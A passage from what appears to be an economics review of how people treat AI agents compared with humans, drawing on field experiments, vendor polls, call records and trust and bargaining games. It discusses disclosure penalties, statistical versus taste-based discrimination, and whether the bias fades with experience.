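The recruiters also showed a mild bias. Among walk-in applicants, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points when the recruiter had conducted the interview and by 7.1 points when the AI had. Recruiters relied more on the language test when the AI had conducted the interview. They may have distrusted the AI's interviews, or just learned more from a conversation they took part in than from a recording.

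### Chat agents in online shops

Newer agents that answer customers in writing have had mixed results. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a large language model agent at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In August 2024 the company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise the agent on simple enquiries, while 345 others answered everything themselves. The two groups together handled 680,676 chats. Fewer than a tenth of all enquiries were simple enough for the agent.

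On those enquiries, the agent made chats shorter but substantially lowered customers' ratings. Yet customers were hardly more likely to come back about the same problem within a week, which suggests that the agent solved it about as often as a person would. Customers may have rated the agent lower because it was an AI, but they may also have disliked how it wrote or how long it took to give up. Wang and colleagues varied who did the work, not what customers knew about it, so the lower ratings do not isolate the penalty for being an AI.

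Human workers kept up the quality of service when the AI agent handed them a technical problem it couldn't solve, but they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions when it handed them a customer who was already annoyed. A customer who gets angry at an AI can therefore receive worse service from the human who replaces it. Workers who took over earlier, on their own initiative, did better.

In the website trial described earlier, Tannenbaum found no such drop in satisfaction. Customers rated the labelled AI sales agent 4.42 out of 5 and human chat staff 4.43. Revenue per visitor, including visitors who ignored the chat window, was 10% higher with the agent than with no agent, so the label evidently did not drive shoppers away in large numbers. Tannenbaum cites a similar experiment by Fang and others, in which a chatbot on an international retail platform raised sales by 16.3% compared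 with offering no service.

Tannenbaum's trial shows how a firm could mistake an agent's poor skill for customer bias. Some visitors met the company's own agent, which it had trained on sales conversations, and others met an agent with the same greeting, label and tools that ran on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. The company's agent converted 21.6% more of the visitors who chatted. Since it matched the human staff, the general-purpose agent would presumably have sold about 18% less than the staff (1 / 1.216 = 0.82). A shop that tried only GPT-5.2 might have blamed that shortfall on customers' dislike of AI, although a better-trained agent with the same label would have closed it.

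These results need some caution. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent, many of the websites came through his own clients and contacts, and no outside statistician reviewed the analysis. The comparison with human staff is also fairly imprecise, since it is compatible with the AI selling anywhere from 5% less to 6% more.

### When the penalty is large, small or reversed

The experiments differ in what the AI asked of people as well as in how they responded.

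| Experiment | What the AI wanted from the person | Comparison | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines vs. Humans* | Agreement to renew a loan | Disclosed or undisclosed | About 80% fewer purchases |
| Xu and colleagues | Interest in a paid job | Disclosed or undisclosed | 11 points fewer responses, no fewer willing drivers |
| Choi and colleagues | Payment of a debt | Obvious AI or human | 12 points less collected by day five |
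| Wang and colleagues | Details of a problem to solve | Supervised AI or human | Lower ratings, similar rate of repeat contact |
| Tannenbaum | A purchase or booking | Labelled AI or human | About equal sales |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Answers to interview questions | Labelled AI or human | 12% more job offers |

People seem to treat an AI worst when it asks them for money they had not planned to pay that day. The loan customers and late borrowers were answering calls they had not asked for, and hanging up suited them. The drivers, applicants and online shoppers wanted something, so rejecting the AI would have hurt them too. This agrees with the laboratory finding that the penalty is largest when people give something away and smallest when their own result depends on cooperation.

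It also matters whether a human makes the important decision. A dispatcher settled the drivers' pay and a recruiter judged the applicants, so neither group had to trust the AI's judgement. An AI that set the freight rate or rejected candidates itself might meet much more resistance. The job-interview experiment is therefore weak evidence about AI agents that make such decisions.

The preference for humans reverses most clearly where dealing with a person is slow or uncomfortable. Applicants could skip the wait by choosing the AI, and some may have been glad to avoid a recruiter's prejudice. Embarrassment can also lead people to prefer an AI. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study in 11 European countries in which people responded to scripted collection calls and felt less judged by an AI voice. But someone who feels less ashamed in front of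 a machine may also find it easier not to pay, which would fit the Chinese results, so a firm can earn less from customers even when they prefer its AI.

Six experiments can't establish which of these differences matters most, because the studies also differ in country, year and quality of software. The 80% penalty comes from the oldest of them, and nobody has repeated those calls with a current voice agent. Repeating them with an undisclosed AI is becoming harder because California and the European Union now have disclosure rules. An experimenter could still vary the options people are given. For example, a recruiter could let some applicants choose between an AI and a human interview now, and others between an AI interview now and a human one in two days. If nearly everyone in the first group chose the human, the 78% would mostly reflect impatience. Varying the delay would also show how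 long applicants would wait for a human interviewer, which is Becker's discrimination coefficient measured in time.

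## Surveys and records from deployed agents

Polls and company records cover far more people and newer agents than the field experiments do. They are weaker evidence about motives, because people don't always do what they tell pollsters, and the companies did not randomly assign callers to different agents.

### What pollsters ask

Independent polls mostly ask about AI in general, not about dealing with AI agents. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in late June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI into everyday life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Pew report from earlier that month, majorities thought that AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk. The worry about personal information could easily make someone reluctant to read a card number to an AI agent,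 while the worry about speed is less relevant to how people treat such agents.

General pessimism about AI is a poor predictor of whether people will use it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults in Pew's earlier survey used chatbots. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. Even if that 16% all used chatbots, at least two thirds of users didn't expect AI to benefit society. A chatbot is usually a tool rather than a counterpart, but the job applicants in the Philippines behaved similarly. Most of those who thought AI would affect them badly at work still chose the AI interviewer.

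Most polls about customer service come from companies that sell it. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) describes an exception, a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 American adults. More than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits. People can want such a right without expecting to use it often.

Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service, commissioned a poll of 1,001 Americans. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* that more than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot, and 44% of those had yelled "human" or "person". Asked for their worst experience in customer service, 25.9% chose "talking to a bot that doesn't understand me", slightly more than chose long waits. Respondents may have chosen that answer because they hate bots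 or because they hate being misunderstood.

Customers can also be angry before the conversation starts. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*, which summarises a 2025 Bloomberg report, describes a human call-centre worker whose customers are often already shouting by the time they accuse her of being an AI. They have just struggled with the automated system that sorts the calls, and then they hear her reading from a script. They treat her badly because they think she is an AI, and they are angry at least partly because the automated system wasted their time.

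Another of Parloa's questions better separates dislike from low expectations. Only 13.6% of respondents trusted an AI with a complex request, but about 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. This suggests that most people don't dislike machines too much to use a competent one. At most about 15% seem opposed to a good automated system, and some of those may have wanted better odds than nine in ten.

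The 85% figure probably overstates acceptance. Respondents risked nothing by saying yes to a hypothetical system, and Parloa benefits if its clients believe that customers will welcome a better bot. The question also didn't compare the system with a human, so someone who would accept it might still prefer a human who solved the same nine problems in ten.

In a May 2026 poll of 693 Americans by Invoca, which sells software for handling sales calls, nearly 60% preferred a human when a human and an AI were equally available, according to ZDNet Korea's *상담원, 사람인 줄 알았는데 AI"…소비자 3명 중 2명은 속는다* (2026). But many respondents probably assumed that the human would solve more problems. The question also doesn't measure how strong the preference is, because even a very slight one decides the choice when nothing else differs. Over a third of respondents had deliberately chosen an AI to avoid waiting on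 hold. This result is more informative because it shows that they found the wait more unpleasant than dealing with an AI.

When an AI handled them badly, Invoca's respondents also blamed the company about 2.7 times as often as they blamed the AI technology. One complained that the company didn't care enough to hire people. Some apparent dislike of AI agents may therefore be resentment of the firms that use them, and more polite agents would do little to reduce that resentment.

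Companies that sell human receptionists have the opposite interest to Parloa's, and their polls make AI look worse. AnswerConnect surveyed 6,000 consumers and found that 78% would choose a business with a human receptionist over one with an AI. It also puts the share of callers who hang up at once on reaching an AI at 29%. Answering Service Care's *Robots Reveal Yourself*, from an answering-service company, reports that 55% of consumers react negatively when an AI identifies itself and that 22% of those hang up immediately. That works out at

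0.55 × 0.22 = 12%

of all consumers, less than half of AnswerConnect's figure. People's memories of how they behave on the phone evidently depend a good deal on who asks and how.

### Calls to AI receptionists

Records of real calls avoid that problem. Upfirst, a company that makes AI receptionists, analysed 450,702 calls to 503 AI receptionists that had each handled at least 200 calls. *AI Customer Service Shift* (ANI, 2026) reports that callers hung up about 20% less often when the greeting disclosed that the receptionist was an AI. Most hang-ups came in the first few seconds, before the caller had dealt with the AI. The greeting, voice, training and other settings explained only about 13% of the variation in hang-up rates between businesses.

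It would be a mistake to conclude that disclosure stops people hanging up. Each business chose its own greeting, and those that disclosed may have differed from the rest in ways that Upfirst could not measure. One likely difference is the number of junk calls they get. Suppose that one caller in ten hangs up on any AI receptionist, whatever it says, and that automated junk calls always end in a hang-up. A business with 100 junk calls in every thousand will record

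900 × 0.10 + 100 = 190 hang-ups,

and a business with 150 will record

850 × 0.10 + 150 = 235.

The first business has 19% fewer hang-ups than the second, although its real customers behaved no differently. If businesses with fewer junk calls also disclosed more often, that alone could produce Upfirst's result. Upfirst's co-founder, Alfredo Salkeld, similarly warns that a raw hang-up rate reflects the reputation of the phone number more than the quality of the receptionist.

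The timing of the hang-ups is another reason for doubt. Disclosure can't reassure callers who hang up before the AI says what it is. If 60% of hang-ups came that early, disclosure would have to prevent half of the remaining 40% to reduce the total by a fifth. It might prevent some, perhaps because callers realise that they haven't reached a voicemail recording, but it is hard to believe that it would prevent half.

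The Sociable reports from the same analysis that callers had roughly 30 to 40% lower odds of hanging up on receptionists that were properly trained on the business and could book appointments, transfer calls or send texts. This finding is similarly hard to interpret, because someone who hangs up after three seconds usually doesn't know what the receptionist can do. The lower odds may instead reflect businesses that take more trouble over everything, or that have more regular customers who call with a definite purpose.

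My AI Front Desk, which also makes AI receptionists, is more cautious about its own records. In one group of calls, the system recorded no speech from the caller. The AI's greeting appears in the records of 32,136 of these calls and is missing from the other 12,135 (27%). The company declines to describe these calls as abandoned, because the caller may have been another machine, the line may have dropped, or the transcript may be incomplete.

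Upfirst's records are still evidence against a very large penalty. The businesses that disclosed had fewer hang-ups than the rest, and if disclosure drove callers away on the scale of the 2019 sales calls, they would have needed extraordinarily patient customers to get that result. Disclosure may have mattered less here because these callers had rung the business themselves and wanted something from it, like the truck drivers and job applicants. Many may also have recognised the AI from its voice, so the disclosure told them little. Upfirst could easily test the effect of disclosure by switching it on and off at random from call to call, much as the travel agency's program changed its agents' names.

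### When an AI agent rings a business

AI agents also telephone businesses for consumers, so staff at shops and insurers have to decide how to treat them. In September 2026 Meta gave its personal agent, Muse, a feature for calling American businesses to book haircuts, ask whether an item is in stock or collect quotes from builders. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini gained a similar feature on 17 November. Rosenberg, a Chicago consultant who sells AI receptionists, admits to nearly hanging up on a caller whose voice was a little too polite.

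Some businesses hang up on AI agents. KSL's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story of September 2026, quotes a Meta employee who said that his insurance company kept hanging up on Muse "when they hear it is AI". Meta responded by letting human contractors make some of the calls for half of its staff. A vice president wrote that tests with human callers suggested a success rate of 95 to 98%, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. Meta withdrew the contractors after employees complained about privacy. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one tester learned only after the call that a person had made it.

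The human callers were better at the job than the AI callers, or at least did it differently, so the gap in their results does not measure the AI penalty. Muse can complete a call when the other side cooperates. Koebler quotes a Meta researcher for whom Muse got through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved a problem with a human representative. To isolate the penalty, Meta would have had to let Muse call some businesses without disclosing that it was an AI, or ask contractors to introduce themselves as AI.

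Other makers of personal agents also hand calls to people, and they give unreliability as the reason. The title of *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article that appears to translate a CNBC report, refers to people's annoyance at calls from AI agents, but the executives it quotes mostly talk about mistakes. Marissa Mayer, who runs the agent company Dazzle AI, described an agent that confused a broken window with a glass tabletop its user wanted to buy, and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit the window. A person sorted this out in seconds. If agents often make such mistakes on calls, a roofer who hangs up on them may be reasonably predicting that the call will go badly.

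An insurer has a further reason to refuse, since it can't easily tell whether the agent really acts for the policyholder. An article in the AI Incident Database lists the need to check for fraud among the risks that AI callers pose for companies, and adds that customers may call about smaller problems once calling takes less effort. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, also expects personal agents to greatly increase demand on phone lines. Long waits on hold discourage trivial calls. When an agent does the waiting, customers have less reason to hold back, and the business has to pay someone to answer.

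Restaurants have complained the most. Amanda Signorelli, who co-owns the Golden Steer in New York, says that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled or contain errors. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) gives the example of a table for five booked for a party of two. When restaurants charge for a cancellation, some customers reply with pages of legal argument. These complaints concern performance and cost, so a manager could make them without disliking AI itself.

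A made-up example shows how far such a manager might go. Say that a table earns £60 if the party turns up and nothing if it doesn't, and that 95% of human callers turn up but only 80% of the parties that AI agents book for. A human's booking is then worth £57 on average and an agent's £48. People who spend ten minutes getting through to a restaurant have shown that they want to eat there, while an agent's call says much less about its user. A deposit of £45, which the restaurant keeps if nobody comes, would make the two equal:

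0.80 × £60 + 0.20 × £45 = £57.

A manager who accepts AI bookings on those terms was worried about empty tables, while one who still refuses either dislikes dealing with an AI or resents the time the calls take.

Dave Strauss's reaction may be closer to dislike. He co-owns Bouchon Racine in London and takes its phone bookings himself. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Strauss grew suspicious of a realistic voice, asked whether it was a bot, and learned that it was. He argued with it and told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it did not argue back. The agent had not yet made a mistake, but Strauss may have expected trouble later. He also probably values talking to his customers, since he chooses to answer the phone every day.

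The booking platforms seem more concerned with volume than with AI itself. *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Resy banned bots after agents that constantly refreshed its pages swarmed its restaurants, while its competitor OpenTable became a commercial partner of Muse. A restaurateur who welcomes Muse's bookings through OpenTable but hangs up when Muse phones objects to the call, not to the customer's use of an AI. We don't know how many restaurateurs object only to the calls and how many object to AI bookings in general. The article notes that nobody has published comprehensive figures on the disruption in Britain, and owners with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters than owners whose AI bookings went smoothly.

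Whatever the motive, refusing an agent's call hurts the person it is calling for. For most diners the loss is small, because they can ring the restaurant themselves. Loosemore raises the possibility that, for some customers, letting an agent call could count as a reasonable adjustment, the British legal term for a change that helps disabled people use a service. A person who can't easily speak on the phone would lose much more from a rule against AI callers than someone who only wanted to avoid waiting on hold.

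### What a price difference would show

Prices could reveal more than polls or complaints, because a customer who pays extra for one kind of provider gives up money to get it. Taxis are a convenient case, since a passenger can sometimes choose between a driverless car and a driven one for the same trip. Suppose, to use invented fares, that the driverless car costs $18 and the driven one $15. By Becker's rule, a passenger takes the driverless car only if

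$18 + d ≤ $15,

so each passenger who takes it has a coefficient of −$3 or lower. In Becker's terms these passengers have a taste for the AI, and would pay at least $3 more for a ride without a driver.

Passengers may have this taste without any affection for machines. A passenger who always tips a driver $3 pays $18 with or without a driver, so her true coefficient could be zero. Others may want to make a private phone call, feel safer alone at night, or think that the software drives better. Thinking the software drives better is a belief about performance and belongs with statistical discrimination, while the wish to be alone is a dislike of human company. To separate these motives, a researcher would have to compare fares including tips, for cars that arrive equally fast, and ask passengers which ride they expect to be safer.

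A premium for driverless cars would be weak evidence of what the average passenger prefers, because it depends on the marginal passenger, the one only just willing to pay it. An operator with few cars can fill them with enthusiasts, but the premium should shrink or turn into a discount as the fleet grows. A discount would not prove that passengers dislike the cars, since it may only reflect lower running costs. The best evidence would come from an app that randomly varied the difference between driverless and human-driven fares and recorded the difference at which each passenger switched.

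Duckbill lets AI agents hand phone calls and errands to human operators for $5 per completed task. If a hairdresser hangs up on an AI agent, the agent's maker can pay $5 to have a person book the appointment. If the appointment is worth less than $5 to the customer, going without it is a smaller loss still. The $5 is the cost of getting around the refusal, whatever the reason for it, and Duckbill charges the same when the agent failed through its own incompetence. It is not an estimate of the hairdresser's discrimination coefficient, which might be a few cents or a hundred dollars.

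## Whether the bias fades with experience

Seeing AI agents perform well should correct people's false beliefs about them but need not remove a dislike of them. In Becker's model, such tastes are fixed, although people sometimes come to like what they are used to.

Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, used this contrast to find out why people discriminated against women on a large website for maths questions. Users vote on each other's posts, and the votes add up to a reputation score shown next to the username. The researchers posted half of their questions from new accounts and half from accounts whose reputation they had built up to the top quarter of the site. They built up the established accounts before giving them male or female names at random, so the men's and women's scores reflected equally good work.

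Women's questions earned fewer votes than men's from new accounts, but more votes from established ones. A dislike of women would have lowered their votes in both cases. An accurate belief that women were worse on average would have mattered less once voters could see a track record, but it could not have led voters to favour women. The reversal makes sense if some voters wrongly underrate women and others know it. Suppose a man's question needs a quality of 60 to win a vote and a woman's needs 70. A voter who knows this will infer that a woman with 500 points is probably better than a man with the same score.

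The same inference may apply to customer ratings of AI agents. Taobao's customers rated its AI agent lower than human staff, although it seemed to solve their problems about as often. If customers generally mark AI agents down, an agent with 4.5 stars has probably done better work than a person with 4.5 stars. A buyer who realised this would prefer the agent, but few are likely to realise it.

Even when posted from new accounts, women's answers earned about as many votes as men's, unlike their questions. The site asks users to judge an answer by whether it is correct and a question by whether it is interesting, useful or well researched, and the criteria for questions leave more room for prejudice. False beliefs about an AI agent should likewise hurt it less when it books a table than when it handles a complaint, because the customer soon knows whether the booking worked but has to decide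 for herself whether the agent understood her complaint.

### How one bad call can last

People can learn from results only if they keep dealing with AI agents. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models employers who know how productive one group of workers is but are unsure about another, and who learn about it only by hiring. Pessimistic mistakes last longer than optimistic ones, because an employer whose first hires from the unfamiliar group do badly stops hiring from it and never finds out if she was wrong, while one whose first hires do well keeps hiring and so corrects any excess optimism. *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market* (Lepage, 2020) shows that this can happen even if both groups are equally productive and no employer starts out prejudiced.

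The 2020 paper also gives a rule for how employers update their beliefs. In the simplest case, one result carries as much weight as the starting belief, and a person's estimate is the average of her starting belief and every result so far. Suppose a customer scores her calls out of 100. Human agents average 70, and she assumes that AI agents do too. The first AI agent she speaks to keeps misunderstanding her and scores 40. Her estimate for AI agents falls to

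(70 + 40) / 2 = 55,

so she asks for a human from then on. Developers then improve AI agents until they average 85, but she still believes 55, because she hasn't spoken to one since. The table shows what would happen if she had to use AI agents again and each one scored 85.

| AI calls so far | Latest score | Her estimate for AI agents | Her next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70 | Either |
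| 1 | 40 | 55 | Human |
| 2 | 85 | 65 | Human |
| 3 | 85 | 70 | Either |
| 4 | 85 | 73 | AI |

The caller would need three good calls with AI agents before she preferred them, but she won't choose to make the first. She keeps calling humans instead, so she appears to dislike machines. Each of those calls gives her service 15 points lower in quality than an AI agent would provide.

Giving up on AI agents may still have been sensible. Lepage compares the employer's problem to a gambler's choice between a machine with known odds and one with unknown odds. After enough losses on the unknown machine, it makes sense to stop playing it. In the customer's case, the result depends on how much the scores of individual calls vary and how unsure she was of her first estimate. If both have a standard deviation of 20 points, then after the bad call she should still think there is about a one in seven chance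 that AI agents are better than humans on average. That possibility may be worth testing for someone who makes such calls every day, but probably not for someone who rings her bank twice a year.

Managers at a large American retailer behaved much as the model predicts. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) analysed records from 2009 to 2016 on about a million workers and more than 27,000 managers. It counted a new hire leaving quickly as a bad experience for the manager, because replacing staff was expensive. Managers who had bad experiences with black workers, especially early in their careers, hired fewer black workers for a long time afterwards, although black and white hires were about equally likely to turn out badly. Managers' first experiences alone reduced later black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 fewer black hires a year.

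Benson and Lepage also found that managers responded to their own experiences but apparently not to those of other managers in the same store. If customers are similar, good reviews may do little to win back someone who has had a bad call herself. Birkelund, Johannessen and colleagues (2020) similarly found, in interviews with 58 employers in Norway, that those with bad experiences of immigrant workers were unwilling to give other applicants from the same group a chance (*Experience, stereotypes and discrimination. Employers' reflection on their hiring behavior*).

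New evidence doesn't always reduce bias, because people may interpret it in a biased way. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (Rackstraw, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which employers' implicit biases affected how they responded to information about the productivity of black and white workers.

Customers have less control than these managers over whom they deal with. When a bank puts an AI agent on its phone line, everyone who calls gets some experience with it. What they learn depends partly on whether they know it is an AI.

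### Choosing between humans and bots

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people in Britain and the United States. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could send both candidates a question and read their replies, then either kept the points or invested them in one candidate, who received 30 points and decided how many to return. Most groups had five selectors, five human candidates and five bots that ran on GPT-4o. Selectors met a different pair of candidates each round, so they could learn what humans and bots were generally like but could not build a relationship with any one candidate.

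In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the humans in the same groups returned 11.4. Nothing on the screen identified the bots, but their messages were about two and a half times as long as the humans', so an attentive selector could have told them apart. Selectors still chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%. A selector who always picked the candidate with the longer reply would have found the most profitable one in 76% of rounds. Even in the second half of the game, selectors found that candidate in only 63% of rounds.

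Selectors did so badly because they credited humans with the bots' generosity. On average they expected 12.8 points from human candidates and 13.7 from bots. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two experiments, shows that the mistake grew over the rounds. In the first round selectors expected 11.8 points from humans, who returned 12.9. By the last round they expected 13.7, but the humans returned only 9.7. Generous bots had raised selectors' expectations of both humans and bots, though encounters with selfish humans also made them expect less from bots.

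When firms don't disclose their AI agents, people may also blame AI for its failures without crediting it for its successes. A caller who gets excellent service from an undisclosed AI will probably credit the staff, while a caller who gets bad service from one soon realises it is an AI. When people know they are dealing with an AI, the experience can also affect how they treat humans afterwards. In two experiments with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger (2025) found that people who had played with a partner described as a bot cooperated less with the next human they met.

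In Jiang and colleagues' second experiment, half of the groups saw icons that marked each candidate as human or bot. In rounds where selectors with icons invested, they chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds and 42% in the last five. These percentages understate the change, because selectors often had no choice between a human and a bot. If pairs formed at random, both candidates were human in two ninths of rounds and both were bots in another two ninths. If selectors were also equally willing to invest in every kind of pair, the share p who chose the human when they had one of each follows from

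2/9 + 5/9 × p = 0.59,

so p was about 66% at the start. The same calculation gives about 36% for the last five rounds.

By the final round, selectors who saw the icons expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. They had also learned that bots kept their promises, while humans tended to return less than they had promised. On average, selectors who saw the icons fell short of the best available payoff by 2.7 points a round, compared with 3.9 for those who didn't. Each version had only 15 groups, and the early preference for humans and the later preference for bots were only just statistically significant. But Jiang and colleagues found the same reversal in their third experiment, which had 18 rounds. Selectors without icons also came to choose bots more often than humans there, but they increasingly kept their points instead of investing them.

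### Whether the selectors' taste changed

The early preference for humans could have come from dislike of bots or from low expectations of them. In the conference paper, Jiang and colleagues tested for dislike by checking whether selectors avoided bots when they expected the same return from both candidates, and found no sign of it. But their data came from the first experiment, in which selectors didn't know which candidates were bots, so the test couldn't detect a dislike of dealing with a known bot.

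The longer paper has better evidence. In the first two rounds with icons, selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet they chose humans in 53% of all rounds and bots in 36%. Low average expectations of bots don't explain this, though the selectors who chose humans may have been the ones who expected more from them. Selectors may also have been less sure of the bots' returns, and some may have wanted to help a person. A human candidate who returned 12 of the 30 points kept 18, which counted towards their pay, whereas the points a bot kept didn't count towards anyone's pay.

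The later switch to bots doesn't show that the taste for humans disappeared. Suppose a selector values choosing a human at 3 points, for whatever reason. At the start she picks the human, because

13.7 − 3 = 10.7

is less than 12.1. At the end she picks the bot, because

18.2 − 3 = 15.2

is more than 13.4. Her expectations have changed enough to outweigh her taste, which is as strong as before. To find out whether tastes change too, a researcher would have to look at late rounds in which a selector expected the same return from a human and from a known bot.

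The bots were also unusually generous, giving back nearly two thirds of the 30 points, and had no principal to earn money for. A firm's sales agent can't be so generous, and selectors would presumably have gone back to choosing humans after experience with an agent that kept most of the money.

### Why ten rounds of bargaining changed little

In the three-player bargaining game, the gap between players labelled human and players labelled AI did not clearly shrink with experience. Godazgar and colleagues estimate that it narrowed by 0.4 pence a round, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 pence of narrowing to 0.4 pence of widening. Over the ten rounds, that interval is consistent with anything from a fall of about 11 pence to a rise of about 4. The average gap was 15 pence, so the bias could have faded considerably without the experiment detecting it. The gap in opening offers also showed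 no clear change.

There is good reason to expect the bias to fade less among the bargainers than in the selection game. Selectors saw how much each candidate would return and learned that bots were more generous. The bargainers had little to learn, because the "AIs" were humans labelled as AIs. They also lost little by being biased. They kept about as much in two-player deals with an AI-labelled partner as with a human-labelled one, whereas a selector who chose a human over a bot gave up about 7 points on average.

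Bargaining may have produced evidence that seemed to justify the bias. A player who gets low offers from both opponents has to accept a small share or risk getting nothing. When she accepts, her opponents may conclude that AIs settle for little and make the next low offer more confidently.

Learning that an AI is kind doesn't always lead people to treat it better, because kindness also makes it easier to exploit. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Karpus and others on people's readiness to exploit benevolent AI. In the selection game, a selector benefits from choosing a generous bot, and her choice also helps the bot succeed. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that her partner always cooperates can earn more by defecting. So people who don't care what happens to an AI may treat it worse as they get to know it.

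On the other hand, people may forgive an AI's failures more easily than a human's. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had adults play a repeated trust game with a human or an AI. Participants trusted the two about equally at the start but later invested more in the AI, and they were more willing to invest again after an investment in it had failed. The researchers also fitted a model in which people adjust their expectations after each result:

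new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation).

Participants had a lower learning rate for bad results from the AI. In an invented example, someone who expects 10 points and gets none lowers her expectation to 6 if her learning rate is 0.4, but only to 8 if it is 0.2. A lower rate makes one bad encounter less likely to put people off for good. Perhaps people don't see a bad result from software as a betrayal, just as the Osaka responders were less angry after bargaining with an AI. Still, a disappointed customer can leave, whereas participants in an experiment come back for the next round anyway.

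### Changes over the years

People have far more experience of AI than they had in 2019, but there is little good evidence on whether they now treat AI agents better. In the 2019 sales calls, customers who had used AI before were less put off by learning that the caller was an AI, which suggests that familiarity helps. In the bargaining game, however, players under 30 showed more bias than players aged 50 or over, even though the younger players have presumably used AI more. Neither comparison follows the same people over time.

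Pew has repeatedly asked Americans the same question, and they grew more worried about AI between 2021 and 2026, even as chatbots became common. But general worry about AI poorly predicts how people treat AI agents, so the trend is weak evidence about the AI penalty.

Comparing experiments from different years is also a weak way to tell whether the bias fades. Disclosure cut sales by about 80% in a 2019 experiment. More recent field experiments mostly found milder reactions, but they took place in other countries and asked people to do different things. Laboratory results suggest the opposite trend, since people trusted ChatGPT less than a human, while the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found almost no average trust penalty for older machines. The machines differed too much to attribute the change to people's attitudes. Researchers could measure the trend properly by repeating one experiment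 every year with the same instructions and new participants.

AI agents have changed so fast that even accurate beliefs about them soon go out of date. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. If a later agent succeeded on 40%, anyone still relying on the earlier result would underestimate it.

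Consider a client who gave the best agent three such projects in October 2025. If success on one project didn't depend on the others, she had a

0.975³ = 93%

chance of seeing it fail all three times, and she would have been right to conclude that AI agents couldn't do the work. With the later agent, the chance of three failures would be

0.6³ = 22%.

But she won't discover this if she stopped using agents in 2025. Some of her caution would still be justified, because even the later agent would fail on most projects.

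Lepage's employers are uncertain about a group whose average productivity stays the same, so a pessimist who stops hiring remains wrong by the same amount. A customer who stops using AI agents becomes more wrong whenever developers improve them. If she knows this, she should give older experiences less weight. If the caller whose estimate fell to 55 thinks that AI agents improve by 10 points a year, her estimate will reach the human average of 70 after a year and a half, and she should then be willing to try one again. She could still be disappointed, because firms often keep an old agent in service long after better ones are available.

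## What the bias costs and who pays

When a buyer negotiates a price £10 lower with an AI agent than she would with a person, she gains £10 and the seller it represents loses £10. Economists call this a transfer, and it leaves the two no poorer overall. If she hangs up instead and a purchase that would have benefited both sides never happens, value is lost because nobody gains what the seller loses. Value is also lost when she turns to a person who does the same job worse or at greater cost.

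A single choice can do both. In Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated. A player who defected against it took eight units instead of five and left its principal with one instead of five. Of the principal's four lost units, three went to the other player and one disappeared. Their trust game was more wasteful, because a first player who kept her two units stopped the experimenter from turning them into six. The share who sent their money fell from 74% to 62% when ChatGPT would decide what to return, so distrust of ChatGPT destroyed an average of

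0.12 × 4 = 0.48 units

per pair, and neither player got any of it.

Whether a refusal destroys value also depends on the reason for it. Suppose a traveller pays a human $50 for a booking that an AI agent would have made equally well for $40. If avoiding the AI is worth $20 to her, she is $10 better off with the human. If she only feared, wrongly, that the AI would lose her booking, she spent the extra $10 on work she didn't need.

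### Losses that become other people's gains

In the three-player bargaining game, most of the money that players lost by being labelled AI went to players labelled human. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round and players labelled human earned £0.879. Groups in which everyone appeared human averaged £0.805, a rough guide to what a player earns when the labels favour nobody. By that standard, players labelled AI earned 8.0 pence too little and players labelled human earned 7.4 pence extra, so nearly half of the 15.4 pence gap was a gain to players labelled human. The totals for each kind of group, calculated from the averages that Godazgar and colleagues report, also support this.

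| Labels in the group | Each "human" earned | Each "AI" earned | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | £0.805 | – | £2.42 |
| Two humans, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 | £2.42 |
| One human, two AIs | £0.873 | £0.756 | £2.39 |
| Three AIs | – | £0.768 | £2.30 |

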